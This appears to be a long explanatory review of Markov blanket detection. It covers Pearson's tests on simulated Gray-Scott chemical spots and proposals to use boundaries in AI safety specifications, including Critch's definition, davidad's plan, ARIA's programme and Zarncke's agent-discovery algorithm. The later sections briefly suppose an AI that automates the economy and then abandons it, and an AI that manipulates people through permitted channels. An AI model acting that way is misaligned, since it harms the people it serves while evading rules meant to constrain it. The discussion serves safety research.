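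The original experiments would benefit from Possati's "gap", the difference in score between the best partition and the runner-up when there are no requirements. It indicates how strongly the data determine the boundary. For the cradle, it would show whether the two common solutions have similar scores. For the cup with nearly identical nodes, the gap was practically zero, yet all five runs under each profile gave the same number of boundary nodes. Repeated fits can therefore agree solely because of the objective, even when the data contain almost no information about where the boundary is.

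## Testing the boundaries of self-replicating chemical spots

Dynamic Markov blanket detection builds the blanket into its model. In an October 2026 preprint, Pearson instead tests for one in a simulated chemical reaction that forms spots. He knows of no earlier direct test of this kind in a spatial system of interacting, self-replicating structures.

### Spots that grow, divide and starve

The simulation uses the Gray-Scott model, which has two chemicals, U and V. One molecule of U reacts with two of V to make three of V, so V catalyses its own production. V also breaks down into an inert product. Fresh U flows in everywhere, and the same flow washes out some of both chemicals. If u and v are the concentrations at a point,

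∂u/∂t = D_u ∇²u − uv² + F(1 − u)
∂v/∂t = D_v ∇²v + uv² − (F + k)v

The first term in each equation is diffusion, which carries a chemical from where it is plentiful to where it is scarce. U diffuses twice as fast as V. The term uv² is the reaction, which uses up U and makes V. The last terms refill u towards 1 at rate F and remove v at rate F + k.

Pearson described the spots in *Complex Patterns in a Simple System* (1993). They appear only at settings where a uniform mixture eventually loses all its V, so a patch rich in V survives only because U keeps diffusing in from around it. A patch grows until this supply can no longer sustain its centre, which then dies out and leaves two spots. Where spots are too crowded, they all collapse at about the same time. *Motility at the origin of life* (2013) describes some of these spots as individuated and precarious, which makes them reasonable stand-ins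 for organisms.

The 2026 simulation uses a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points whose opposite edges join. A spot has a radius of about 20 grid points. The population never settles. Spots that die last a median of 555 steps, and those that divide last a median of 1,265. The long run provides 96,315 observations, or about 190 spots per snapshot, and the three ensembles of separate runs add another 1.4 million observations.

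### Drawing the boundary first

Pearson finds the spots in each snapshot from v alone, in four steps.

1. Choose a cut-off that splits the values of v into high and low, and count every point above it as part of a spot.
2. Mark the peaks of v that lie at least 24 points apart, one for each spot.
3. Turn v upside down, so that each spot becomes a bowl with its mark at the bottom. Fill all the bowls at the same rate, and draw a line wherever water from two bowls meets.
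4. Merge touching regions if circles of the same area would overlap, because the filling can cut one spot in two.

He then reduces each spot to a few numbers. The inside, X, is the average v in the spot's core, at least half a radius in from the edge. The outside, Y, is the average v in a ring 24 points wide just beyond the edge. The boundary, B, is a pair of numbers, the net fluxes of U and V across the edge. A net flux is the amount of a chemical that diffuses out minus the amount that diffuses in.

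Friston also expects a blanket to change slowly and to have a sensory and an active side. The spots meet these conditions only in part. A typical spot moves 3% of its radius in the 14 steps or so that the empty background needs to recover from a disturbance. But the fluxes lose most of their correlation with their earlier values after about 60 steps, compared with 48 for the inside and 62 for the outside, so the boundary changes more slowly than the inside but not the outside. U flowed in and V flowed out in all of the roughly 96,000 observations. That resembles one sensory and one active channel, but a region chosen for its high v would almost have to behave this way, and Pearson gives this result little weight.

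### The linear test

A partial correlation is the correlation between the errors of two straight-line fits, one predicting X from the flux and the other predicting Y from the flux. The fluxes of U and V have a correlation of −0.98, so Pearson combines them into a single number for this test.

In the long simulation run, accounting for flux shrinks the correlation between inside and outside from −0.24 to −0.19. The shared variance, which is the square of the correlation, falls from 5.8% to 3.6%, a reduction of 38%. The reduction is between 38% and 40% in the ensembles. The remaining correlation is negative in 999 of the 1,000 runs of the first ensemble.

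### Estimating nonlinear dependence

Correlation misses any relation that doesn't follow a straight line, so Pearson also estimates the conditional mutual information I(X;Y|B). Sorting the observations into bins would not work well. With 20 bins for each of the four variables, there would be 160,000 cells, and he works with samples of 8,000 observations. He uses a nearest-neighbour method, in which the data set the scale. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, developed the version for two variables, and others extended it to conditional mutual information. For each spot in the sample, the procedure is:

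1. Find the distance ε to the fifth-nearest other spot in the space of X, Y and B, where distance means the largest difference in any one variable.
2. Count the spots within ε when one compares B alone (n_B), X and B (n_XB), and Y and B (n_YB).
3. Calculate ψ(5) + ψ(n_B) − ψ(n_XB) − ψ(n_YB).

The estimate is the average of the last quantity over all spots. The function ψ, called the digamma function, is close to the natural logarithm, so each spot contributes roughly

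ln [ 5 n_B / (n_XB n_YB) ]

Suppose that 100 spots have nearly the same flux as a given spot. Of these, 20 also have a similar inside and 25 a similar outside. If inside and outside were independent given the flux, one would expect 100 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 5 spots to match on all three. Five do, so the contribution is ln 1 = 0. If only 10 had a similar inside and five still matched on all three, the expected number would be 2.5. The actual number would be twice that, and the contribution would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

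The calculation needs all the variables on a common scale. Fluxes in the simulation are around 0.0001 and concentrations around 0.1, so a distance that separates concentrations would treat nearly all fluxes as equal, and conditioning on them would have almost no effect. Pearson therefore rescales every variable to the same spread.

To judge an estimate, one needs to know what values a finite sample would give if X and Y were independent given B. Shuffling X among all the spots would give the wrong comparison, because it would also destroy the relation between X and the flux. Runge (2017), in *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information*, instead gives each observation the X value of a neighbour, meaning another observation with nearly the same B. This preserves the relations of X and Y to B but removes any further link between X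 and Y. Runge found that swapping among too many neighbours makes the shuffled estimates too low, which leads to false detections. Swapping among only one to three barely changes the data, so a test can miss real dependence. Swapping among five to ten worked well.

Pearson shuffles each sample 300 times in this way. He checked the procedure on 48 artificial data sets in which X and Y were independent given B by construction. It gave false alarms on about 6% of them, close to the expected 5%, so the test doesn't seem prone to false alarms. However, Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, cite a proof by Shah and Peters that no test can control false alarms for every continuous distribution and still detect any dependence. Every such test therefore relies on some assumption, and the assumption here is that spots with nearly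 the same flux are interchangeable.

The table gives averages over 20 samples from the long run.

| What one knows about the boundary | Dependence between inside and outside (nats) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 | |
| Flux of U and V | 0.130 | up 73% |
| Concentration of U and V at the boundary | 0.061 | down 19% |

Conditioning on the flux raised the dependence between inside and outside in all 20 samples, and the estimates were 21 to 32 standard deviations above the shuffled ones. The ensembles gave a similar figure, 0.147 nats. Pearson also sorted the spots of one ensemble into 20 groups with similar flux and estimated the ordinary mutual information within each. If flux screened the inside from the outside, the mutual information would be near zero in every group. It was higher than in the whole population in 17 of the 20 groups, and almost twice as high in one.

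The dependence can rise by 73% while the linear test shows a 38% fall, because the linear test detects only part of it. Kraskov and colleagues note that the mutual information of Gaussian variables with correlation r is −½ ln(1 − r²). This gives 0.030 nats for a correlation of −0.24 and 0.018 nats for −0.19. The linear relation therefore accounts for about 40% of the dependence before conditioning and about a seventh of it afterwards.

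### Why knowing the flux makes things worse

Pearson's explanation is that flux is a collider, a common effect of two causes. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study Data* illustrates colliders with the patients of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Suppose one person in ten has an ear infection, one in ten independently has a throat infection, and people go to the clinic exactly when they have at least one. In the whole population, knowing whether someone has an ear infection gives no information about whether they have a throat infection. Among the patients, someone without an ear infection must have a throat infection, while someone with an ear infection has only a 10% chance of having a throat infection too. Looking only at patients fixes the value of the common effect, which makes the two causes dependent.

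Flux depends on the difference between the concentrations on either side of the edge, and once that difference is known, learning one concentration gives information about the other. An example is the symmetric chain of three variables from the linear theory, in which neighbours influence each other equally, much as under diffusion. Its inside x and outside y have a correlation of 0.33, which vanishes once the boundary b is known. The flux between inside and boundary is proportional to x − b, and conditioning on it raises the correlation between x and y to 0.50. So the same boundary can screen the inside from the outside perfectly when described by its state, yet strengthen the dependence between them when described by its flux.

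The spots behave similarly. Conditioning on the boundary's concentration lowers the dependence between the inside and the surroundings, while conditioning on its flux raises it. The rise alone doesn't prove that flux is a collider. Even if flux were a cause and not an effect, conditioning on it could raise the dependence, provided the inside affected the surroundings in opposite ways at high and low flux. But the collider explanation is plausible here because the flux is calculated directly from the concentrations on both sides.

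The collider effect also raises a doubt about the linear result. In the chain, conditioning on the difference adds positive dependence. The inside and outside of the spots are negatively correlated, so the same effect would bring their correlation closer to zero, and some of the 38% reduction may be cancellation rather than screening. When Pearson also conditions linearly on the spot's radius and shape, the correlation changes sign, to +0.25. He attributes this to the close relation between radius and flux, which makes the adjusted flux almost a readout of the inside.

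He also tested less interesting explanations for the remaining dependence between inside and outside. Accounting for the number of neighbours makes the remaining correlation slightly stronger. Subtracting each snapshot's average, which removes anything that affects the whole grid at once, changes it by about 4%. Comparing each spot only with its own past and future gives −0.26, so the result does not come from mixing different kinds of spot. The correlation is weakest in the youngest third of spots (−0.10) and about four times stronger in older ones, which suggests that it builds up during a spot's life. Adding a chemical memory to the model makes little difference.

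### A thick band, and disks with nothing in them

If the edge of a spot does not screen, a wider strip around it might. Pearson's first attempt to test this was flawed. Conditioning on the flux and on the average u in seven shells outside the spot reduced the dependence from 0.134 to 0.001 nats. But the shells lay inside the ring that defines the outside and accounted for 86% to 92% of the variation in Y, so this was close to conditioning on the outside itself. Seven columns of random noise, which cannot screen anything, also reduced the estimate, to 0.046 nats. Averin and colleagues list this kind of weakness among the general problems of nearest-neighbour tests, whose estimates become less reliable as the number of conditioning variables grows.

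In the better design, which Pearson fixed in advance, he takes a band of a given width around the spot and summarises it by three averages of u and three of v. He measures the dependence between the inside and an outside shell that starts where the band ends. As a control, he repeats this with "placebo disks" of the same size placed where there is no spot.

| Band width (grid points) | 0 (flux only) | 8 | 16 | 24 | 40 |
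|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence for spots (nats) | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Dependence for empty disks (nats) | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.006 |

Negative values are estimation noise, and wider bands also give values near zero. A band of 24 points, slightly more than the radius of a spot, screens the inside almost completely from what lies beyond it. A band of 16 points is enough for an empty disk.

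The placebo disks suggest that any patch of this field, not just a spot, has a blanket one radius thick. Diffusion and reaction act locally, so the state of a wide enough strip carries nearly everything that connects the two sides. A detector that looked for the thinnest screening band would choose the empty disks over the spots. The only difference specific to the spots is that the dependence persists about 8 points further.

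The band is also an odd boundary. A spot with a radius of 21 points and its 24-point-wide band together cover about 6,400 grid points, more than three quarters of them in the band. The grid holds about 190 spots, which leaves an average of about 5,400 points per spot, so the band around one spot will usually include parts of its neighbours.

Some of the drop from the flux-only values to the others may come from the estimator, since the flux-only values are conditioned on two numbers and the others on eight. The random-noise check suggests that this effect could be large. It is unlikely to explain the difference between spots and disks at the same band width, because the number of variables is the same for both.

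### Replies open to a defender of blankets

Pearson claims only that the thin boundaries he tested are not blankets, at a single setting of a single model. The weakest point of the test is its coarse summary of the boundary B. The edge of a spot is about 130 grid points long, so u and v along it make about 260 numbers, which Pearson replaces with two. Coarse summaries of X and Y are safe, but a poor summary of B would leave dependence between X and Y even if the full edge were a perfect blanket, like the unreliable reading of a bit in the earlier example. It is fair to object that nobody has tested the full edge, although no current estimator could condition on 260 numbers with the data available.

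However, theory gives little reason to expect the full edge to pass. The linear theory guarantees a blanket at a single instant only in equilibrium or under special conditions, and the Gray-Scott reaction is irreversible. Pearson could not calculate how far the model is from equilibrium, because the rate of entropy production becomes infinite when a reaction has no reverse.

A second reply is that blankets concern histories. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) states the condition in terms of the paths of sensory data and actions over time, and *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (Friston, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2024) presents the free energy principle as a way to model dependence between states or trajectories. Pearson, who tested only single instants, accepts that a blanket may more naturally concern history. But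 for equations like these, the path condition holds too easily. For any fixed closed curve on the grid, the concentrations along it at every moment and the starting state inside it determine everything that later happens inside, so the outside adds no information about the inside beyond what the two starting states had in common. This is as true of a curve around empty background as of one around a spot, so the reply protects the principle but doesn't help to find the spots.

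A defender of Friston's construction could also object that Pearson's equations are deterministic. The construction assumes constant random noise and a steady distribution over the states of the whole system, which here has about two million variables. Repeating the test with a little noise at every step would be a straightforward way to check whether this matters.

The way Pearson draws the spots could also create dependence, because which points count as inside depends on the values of v there and nearby. Selecting regions by v is therefore a kind of conditioning, like selecting people who go to a clinic. Pearson repeated the test with a fixed cut-off and no filling of bowls, and conditioning on flux again raised the nonlinear dependence, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. In the linear test, the remaining correlation was −0.26 when he left out touching pairs of spots, but only −0.07 when he separated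 those pairs and included them. Among the separated pairs alone, conditioning on flux reduced a small dependence from 0.039 to 0.017 nats. The main result therefore holds under a second method, though its size depends on how touching spots are handled. Both methods still choose spots by their concentration of V, so they don't rule out the selection effect.

Finally, a defender can argue that exact screening is too strict a requirement, and that the band leaves less than 0.01 nats unscreened, which fits the argument that large systems have weak blankets. Pearson agrees that the band screens approximately, but the empty disks pass the same test, so passing it is no reason to treat a spot as inferring the state of its surroundings.

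Pearson used Anthropic's Claude extensively to write code, run analyses and draft the text. He takes responsibility for the results and has published the code and the starting field, so others can repeat the test.

### A free energy without a blanket

Pearson also calculated a free energy for the spots to see whether a sensible curve would appear even though the blanket had failed. The calculation needs a hidden state, observations of it, and a belief about it. He took the concentration outside the spot as the hidden state s and the two fluxes as the observations o. For the belief q, he used a bell curve centred on a straight-line prediction of the outside from the inside. With Gaussian distributions fitted to the data,

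F = −ln p(o) + KL( q ‖ p(s|o) )

The first term of F is the surprisal of a spot's flux among all the spots. The second is the gap between the assigned belief and the best one that the flux allows. The median gap is only 0.010 nats, while F is around −22, a value that depends on the scale of the flux. F therefore measures almost entirely how unusual the flux is, and the "belief" hardly affects it.

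Pearson followed 689 divisions and averaged the curves around them. F rises as a spot approaches division, drops when it divides, and then rises again in the daughters. He had originally expected a free energy to show this pattern. But the average squared difference between a spot's profile of v and the typical profile, which involves no inference, gives nearly the same curve, with a correlation of 0.93. The spot's total reaction rate also follows F closely, because the inflow of U has to supply what the reaction consumes. Spot size accounts for about a third of the variance that the two measures share across individual spots.

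The model's equations contain no beliefs, observations or hidden states, so F would have the same value whether or not the spots inferred anything. One could fit the same free energy to the empty disks, which also have an inside, a surrounding ring and a flux.

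## Boundary definitions for AI safety and the search for agents in unlabelled data

An approximate blanket, like the thick band around Pearson's spots, may still be useful for protecting what lies inside it. Some AI safety researchers want to protect people by forbidding a powerful AI system from harming them, but software can only check a prohibition that has precise terms. A full theory of what people value would supply such terms, but nobody has one. A rule against crossing people's boundaries needs much less, provided one can compute the boundaries from how the world behaves.

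Most of this work builds on the definition in Critch (2022), *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. Critch's examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a garden fence and a national border. He speculated that very different beings could agree to respect one another's boundaries, because mutual information and causation mean the same thing whatever one wants. He hoped to apply the definition to eight problems in AI safety, such as confining an AI system to a few output channels and building one that accepts correction.

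### An approximate, directed blanket

Critch defines a living system as a part of the world with a boundary that approximately separates its interior from everything else. Influence flows outwards through the boundary's active part and inwards through its passive part. The boundary and interior together make decisions that maintain this arrangement.

At each time step, he divides the state of the world into four variables:

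- V, the viscera, which is his name for the interior (the internal states)
- A, the active boundary, which the viscera mostly control (the actions)
- P, the passive boundary, which the environment mostly controls (the perceptions)
- E, the environment (the external states)

The division must leave nothing out and count nothing twice, so the four variables together describe the entire world. The world's next state depends only on its present state and chance. Two quantities then measure how far the boundary leaks:

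Infiltration = Agg over t of I(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1} ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t)
Exfiltration = Agg over t of I(P_{t+1}, E_{t+1} ; V_t | A_t, P_t, E_t)

Agg combines the values for all time steps into one number, for example by averaging them or taking the largest. Infiltration is the information the environment carries about the system's next interior and actions, beyond what the system's present state carries. It resembles the non-closure term of Krakauer and colleagues, but leaves out the system's next perceptions, because the environment is supposed to affect those. Exfiltration is the reverse. It would be high if outsiders could learn someone's thoughts other than through what the person says or does.

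If both are zero, the inside and outside influence each other only through the channels that the four equations for sparse coupling allow. Critch calls such a boundary an approximate directed Markov blanket. He does not assume a steady state, so the failures of steady-state blankets away from equilibrium do not count against his definition.

Inside and outside can still be dependent when infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. Suppose that at every step V and E both take the value of the same new coin flip. Neither one's present value helps to predict the next flip, so both measures are zero, yet V and E always agree. Critch's diagram of influences excludes a shared cause of this kind, but his two formulas would not detect one.

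The requirement that the system make decisions is harder to formalise. Critch describes the system by a decision rule, a function that takes V, A and P and returns probabilities for the next V and A. The rule has no access to E, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. If the rule's error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of Critch's two suggestions, the smallest average error that any rule can achieve at a given step equals the infiltration at that step. The error measures only how well the rule predicts the system, so a system that consistently makes bad decisions can fit its rule as well as one that makes good decisions.

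A system survives, in this sense, as long as the same rule keeps describing it, so its decisions must not destroy the conditions under which the rule holds. Critch also defines a "situation rule", which predicts the next P and E from A, P and E, and he requires the environment to stay hospitable enough for the system's own rule to keep holding.

Scott Garrabrant, another AI safety researcher, called the post his favourite on the forum LessWrong in the past year, but he doubts that boundaries divide cleanly into active and passive parts. Some features, such as a handshake, seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. Critch suggests settling such cases with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that credits each party with the average amount it adds across every order in which the parties could join. Each feature then goes to the side that controls it more. Garrabrant accepts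 that this produces a division, but not that the two categories are natural.

### One leak, worked by hand

Let E be the setting of a machine, which is a fresh coin flip at every step. P is a light that shows the machine's previous setting, V is a person's belief about the setting, and A is what the person says. Without a leak, the person believes the light and then reports the belief:

P′ = E, V′ = P, A′ = V

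Now suppose that in one step out of ten, chosen at random, the machine acts directly on the person's brain and sets the belief to the machine's current setting, so that V′ = E.

To someone who knows only V, A and P, the machine's present setting is still a fair coin flip. It matches the light half the time, and then the leak makes no difference. Otherwise the leak changes the belief with probability 0.1. Overall, the next belief differs from the light with probability 0.05, which amounts to 0.286 bits of uncertainty. For someone who also knows E, the uncertainty is zero when machine and light match and 0.469 bits when they don't, or 0.234 bits on average. So

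Infiltration = 0.286 − 0.234 = 0.052 bits per step

Exfiltration is zero because the machine ignores the person. The table shows what happens if the environment does something else instead.

| What the environment does | Infiltration per step (bits) |
|---|---|
| Affects the person only through the light | 0 |
| Overwrites the belief in one step out of ten | 0.052 |
| Overwrites the belief at every step | 1 |
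| Overwrites the belief at every step, always with the same value | 0 |
| Kills the person without warning, with probability 0.001 per step | 0.011 |

Infiltration evidently doesn't measure harm, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of death scores lower than an occasional false belief about a machine. The fourth row shows a more serious problem. Infiltration can never exceed the uncertainty about E that remains once V, A and P are known, so an intruder whose behaviour is completely predictable scores zero even if it has total control. One could fix this by calculating infiltration as if E were set at random, much as the causal version of the autonomy measure does for a system's own state.

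The result also depends on whether the measure averages over time steps or takes their maximum. If the machine overwrites the belief at one fixed step in a thousand, the average is 0.001 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. For the leak that operates throughout with probability 0.1, both are 0.052 bits. The steady leak therefore ranks as worse than the single takeover by the average, but not by the maximum.

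These become a problem when someone uses infiltration to define a violation. They are not mistakes in Critch's definition, which defines living systems and does not measure injury.

### Boundaries in a safety specification

Chris Lakin, who wrote a series of LessWrong posts about boundaries, defines boundary violations in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) as infiltration across the Markov blankets of humans. Lakin's main hypothesis is that most, and perhaps all, active harm from AI forcefully violates the causal separation between people and their surroundings. For example, murder violates a physical boundary, and mind control violates an informational one.

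Lakin accepts that real boundaries leak, since viruses get in and the brain's electrical activity gets out. But people work to reduce the leakage, just as a bacterium takes in substances through its gates and channels and resists being pierced. This upkeep could help distinguish a person from one of Pearson's empty disks, which also has an approximate Markov blanket but does nothing to maintain it. Lakin does not propose a way to measure upkeep.

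David Dalrymple (davidad) has proposed the most developed plan for using boundaries. In his Open Agency Architecture, proposed in December 2022, people use language models to help write their requirements in the formal language of a detailed model of the world. A highly capable AI system stays confined and produces only plans for limited tasks over limited periods. People use a plan only if they can verify that it meets the requirements.

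Davidad's "deontic sufficiency hypothesis", which Lakin quotes in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), concerns what the requirements should be. The hypothesis is that some set of features of possible futures, all understandable to people, meets two conditions. Keeping every feature near zero makes existential safety very likely, and doing so is feasible with technology within reach. Davidad was optimistic about this largely because of Critch's and Garrabrant's work on boundaries, and he wanted boundary crossings to be among the features.

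Most of these requirements prohibit outcomes, so nobody has to specify a good future. This also limits what they can achieve. Lakin quotes an explanation of the plan, according to which it could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the blanket and treating it would mean crossing the boundary. According to *boundaries for formalizing an mvp morality* (2023), davidad imagined a "night watchman" AI that guarantees its citizens only basic security, and one way he envisaged building it was to give an AI the task of minimising boundary violations. Lakin disagreed with that implementation.

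In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024), davidad describes his ultimate goal as formalising rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He agrees that Markov blankets are a natural way to locate the boundaries that matter. But he considers the single global clock in Critch's formalism clearly inadequate, and would prefer to assume only that some events causally precede others.

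He also expects people to help create the vocabulary of the world-model, and says that identifying the entities with boundaries might be a layer of interpretation on top of it. This would make detection much easier. If the model already has variables for people, nobody has to find them in unlabelled data, and the remaining question is what counts as crossing a boundary.

### The programme in 2026

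The British research funding agency ARIA took up davidad's wider plan in a programme called Safeguarded AI, with roughly £50 million in funding. Davidad no longer runs the programme, and Nora Ammann is now its director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists davidad as a technical advisor.

The programme's purpose has changed too. Under the original thesis, from early 2024, it aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees of safety, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA therefore moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to software tools, and shifted its focus to making society more resilient.

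The tools should let large numbers of AI agents produce software and models with formal proofs of correctness. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027. One of Ammann's examples of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. She wants the people affected to deliberate about which risks are acceptable. The tools are designed to check many kinds of specification, and a rule about personal boundaries could be one of them. The definition still attracts interest on LessWrong, where new posts cited Critch as late as June 2026.

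### Why respecting boundaries would not be enough

Davidad agrees with Lakin that protecting boundaries is not sufficient for safety, and that things like clean air and water would have to be specified separately. One reader of Lakin's compilation makes the stronger objection that no finite list of rules would ensure humanity's survival. For example, an AI system could automate the whole economy, wait until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stop maintaining it, so that everyone dies without the AI ever crossing anybody's boundary.

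Lakin replies that if the AI had agreed to support people, breaking the agreement would be a form of theft, because those people had planned their lives around it. This answer covers only an AI that made such an agreement. Critch's definition does somewhat better because it includes a hospitable environment among the requirements for survival, but a rule that only forbids infiltration leaves out that requirement.

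Manipulation is a harder case because it uses the permitted channel. In the example of the machine and the light, if the machine can choose what the light shows, it controls the person's belief completely with zero infiltration, because the belief depends only on the light. Lies and addictive videos likewise reach people through their eyes and ears. A reader of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* argues more generally that knowing an attacker can only come through the front door doesn't help much if one cannot tell which visitors are attackers. The same reader suggests that, against a superintelligent environment that does not filter its own messages for safety, the only responsible choice might be to accept no input at all for a very long time. Lakin agreed with the main point and hoped that a later proposal would address it.

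Some crossings are also welcome. A surgeon cuts into a patient to remove a tumour, and a system that prevented every crossing would stop the operation. Davidad would solve this with "boundary protocols", under which people can agree to a crossing, but he does not yet see how to work out the mathematics. Critch's account suggests a partial answer. In his example, two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. Alex does not violate Bailey's boundary if Bailey's own decision rule keeps operating and decides to open up. Likewise, the surgeon does not violate the patient's boundary if the patient agrees to the operation, unless somebody has manipulated the patient into agreeing.

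A boundary-based definition of safety must also specify how much crossing to tolerate. A reader of the dialogue between Lakin and davidad asks whether the carbon dioxide in one's breath violates other people's boundaries, how much alcohol one may serve them, and when a fetus or baby gets a boundary. Another reader, commenting on Critch's post, points out that dying people lose their agency gradually over years. Information theory can't answer these questions, so whoever sets the thresholds has to rely on the values that the approach was supposed to avoid.

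One violation can also prevent others, as when killing a dictator would prevent a war. Lakin considers minimising the total number of violations, but dislikes how close this comes to utilitarianism, which judges actions by their total consequences. A total would also need a common unit, and the table of leaks suggests that bits would be a poor choice.

### An agent that moves

A rule about blankets also has to specify which variables belong to the blanket. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that this is impossible for a moving agent, crediting the argument to Sam Eisenstat.

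Demski starts from a network with a node for each small region of space at each moment. A blanket is a set of nodes that separates the nodes inside it from those outside. This definition works for an agent that stays still or follows a predictable path. But most things we'd call agents change direction in response to what happens around them, so no fixed set of nodes will contain the agent and nothing else.

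Suppose a grasshopper jumps one place left or right at each step, depending on sounds that are equally likely to come from either side. After ten jumps it could be in any of 11 places. A set of nodes that is certain to contain it must include all 11, although the grasshopper is in only one of them. A set that includes only the most likely place contains the grasshopper about 25% of the time.

Demski argues that a Markov blanket can't follow a grasshopper whose path is unknown in advance, because a blanket is a property of the whole probability distribution and doesn't depend on which outcome occurs. If the values of all variables were already known, any set of nodes would trivially be a blanket. A model could include a node for "the grasshopper at step ten", wherever it may be, but it would then already contain a label for the grasshopper, and the blanket would no longer be needed to find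 it.

John Wentworth, also an AI safety researcher, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket is too narrow. He argued that a blanket can be any random variable that makes two parts of the world independent, not only a set of nodes. One example is the temperature of the grasshopper's surface, wherever that surface is. Demski came to accept this and no longer endorses his original claim.

Wentworth also objected to his own reply. We need to know where the agent will be to know which function of the underlying variables gives its surface temperature, so if we know the function, we have presumably already conditioned on something that picks out the agent. The simple setup therefore lacks a part that specifies where the agent is. Demski does not think that knowing the function reveals the location, since one can know that surface temperature and lighting form a blanket without knowing where the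 skin is. But both want the formalism to handle agents whose position is uncertain, so it must include the position somewhere.

Suppose the grasshopper is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 places, and that complete descriptions of its inside and of its surroundings each reveal which place it is in. The two descriptions then share 10 bits of information about its location. If its surface temperature is the same everywhere, conditioning on that temperature removes none of the shared information, so the temperature alone is not a Markov blanket. Conditioning on location as well removes all 10 bits. The labels that Beck and Ramstead learn from data are one way to supply the missing location variable.

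A more general blanket also has a drawback. Demski notes that a variable built from many nodes may not correspond to anything in the causal diagram, so inputs and outputs, which Critch's active and passive parts require, are no longer automatically defined. Another participant in the discussion suggested accepting only summary variables for which an intervention on the summary matches some intervention on the underlying nodes.

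Critch's formalism allows moving boundaries, because V, A, P and E are functions of the state of the whole world and not sets of places. But it also allows functions that have nothing to do with organisms. In the three-bit system from the discussion of self-predicting scores, two bits are fresh coin flips at every step, and the third is set to preserve the parity of all three. If V is the parity, E is the first two bits, and A and P are empty, then V and E together determine the state without redundancy, and infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. The parity therefore has a perfect information boundary, and only the requirement that a living system make decisions can exclude it.

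### Unsupervised Agent Discovery

Gunnar Zarncke, who runs the German non-profit aintelope, tried to find agents without any labels. He published the method, Unsupervised Agent Discovery, with code in December 2025. Foresight Institute's *Gunnar Zarncke* page lists it as a 2026 project and describes its aim as showing which parts of a complex system are really acting, what they want and how they influence one another. Regulators could then detect agents without relying on what the designers say.

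Zarncke's motivation is that human intuitions about agents work well for animals and people but might fail for something spread over many computers and human operators. He considers it more dangerous to overlook an agent than to see one too many. His test data come from a simulation with an adjustable number of simple controllers in a shared environment. Each controller is a finite-state machine, a device with a few internal states that switches between them by fixed rules. The algorithm receives the numbers without being told which controller they belong to, and then proceeds as follows:

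1. Filter the variables for activity.
2. Group them into N clusters according to their mutual information.
3. Test whether each cluster meets the blanket condition, up to a tolerance of ε of remaining mutual information.
4. If the tests fail, reduce N and return to step 2.
5. Label the variables in each cluster as sensory, active or internal, and all the others as external.

Step 2 uses agglomerative clustering, a standard method that starts with each variable in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two most closely related clusters until N are left. This method would miss relations that involve three variables at once. If a controller combines its sensor and its memory as in the XOR system, its action shares no information with either one alone, so the algorithm has no basis for grouping the three.

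For step 3, Zarncke states a condition from the free energy literature. Given a cluster's present internal, sensory and active states, its next internal state I′ must be independent of the next external state E′:

p(I′, E′ | I, S, A) = p(I′ | I, S, A) p(E′ | I, S, A)

This condition is not equivalent to zero infiltration. The machine that overwrites a person's belief passes the test, because its next setting is a coin flip independent of everything before it. It would pass even if it overwrote the belief at every step, when infiltration would be 1 bit by Critch's measure. But the condition detects the shared coin flip that both of Critch's measures miss. A detector could test for both kinds of dependence at once by checking whether, given the cluster's present state, its next internal and active states are independent of the present external state and the next sensory and external states.

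The condition in step 4 also holds trivially if nothing is left outside the cluster. This can happen when N falls to 1, because every active variable then belongs to the same cluster. With a strict tolerance, the search could therefore end by classifying the whole simulation as one agent.

### What the simulated controllers showed

Zarncke found that controllers quickly merge into a single agent if they share resources or otherwise interact. He thinks this makes sense, because interacting controllers are dependent and a very small ε does not allow for dependence. A larger ε might keep them separate. Zarncke proposes choosing the ε that minimises predictive regret, the avoidable error in predicting internal variables from external ones. Merging is still an awkward limitation, because the method is partly meant for studying how agents influence one another, and the agents that interact most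 are the most likely to merge.

Controllers that do exactly the same thing also count as one agent. Zarncke gives the example of solar panels in different places that respond to sunlight in the same way. The clustering groups them because each panel's record predicts the others', and the blanket test then confirms the cluster. He found this counterintuitive at first but came to accept it. Doubrovinski's proof about identical copies suggests that more data would not help tell the panels apart without an intervention.

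The algorithm also needs a lot of data and is likely to misclassify variables that rarely change. If a variable has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching at each step, it never switches in 37% of recordings with 1,000 steps, and in those recordings it shares no information with any other variable. Zarncke rewrote his state machines to avoid rare changes, and says that a practical version should flag such variables. This may be the most serious of the three problems for AI safety, because an inspector would want to find behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances.

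Zarncke reports these results as lessons, without figures. He does not say what proportion of variables the algorithm labelled correctly, although the simulation provides the correct labels. He also does not report how the clusters change with ε, the length of the recording or the number of controllers, or how another clustering method would perform on the same data. He acknowledges that the method does not yet find agents in real-world data. The computation grows combinatorially with the number of variables, an unrecorded common cause can put the boundaries in the wrong place, and an agent may change its behaviour during the recording.

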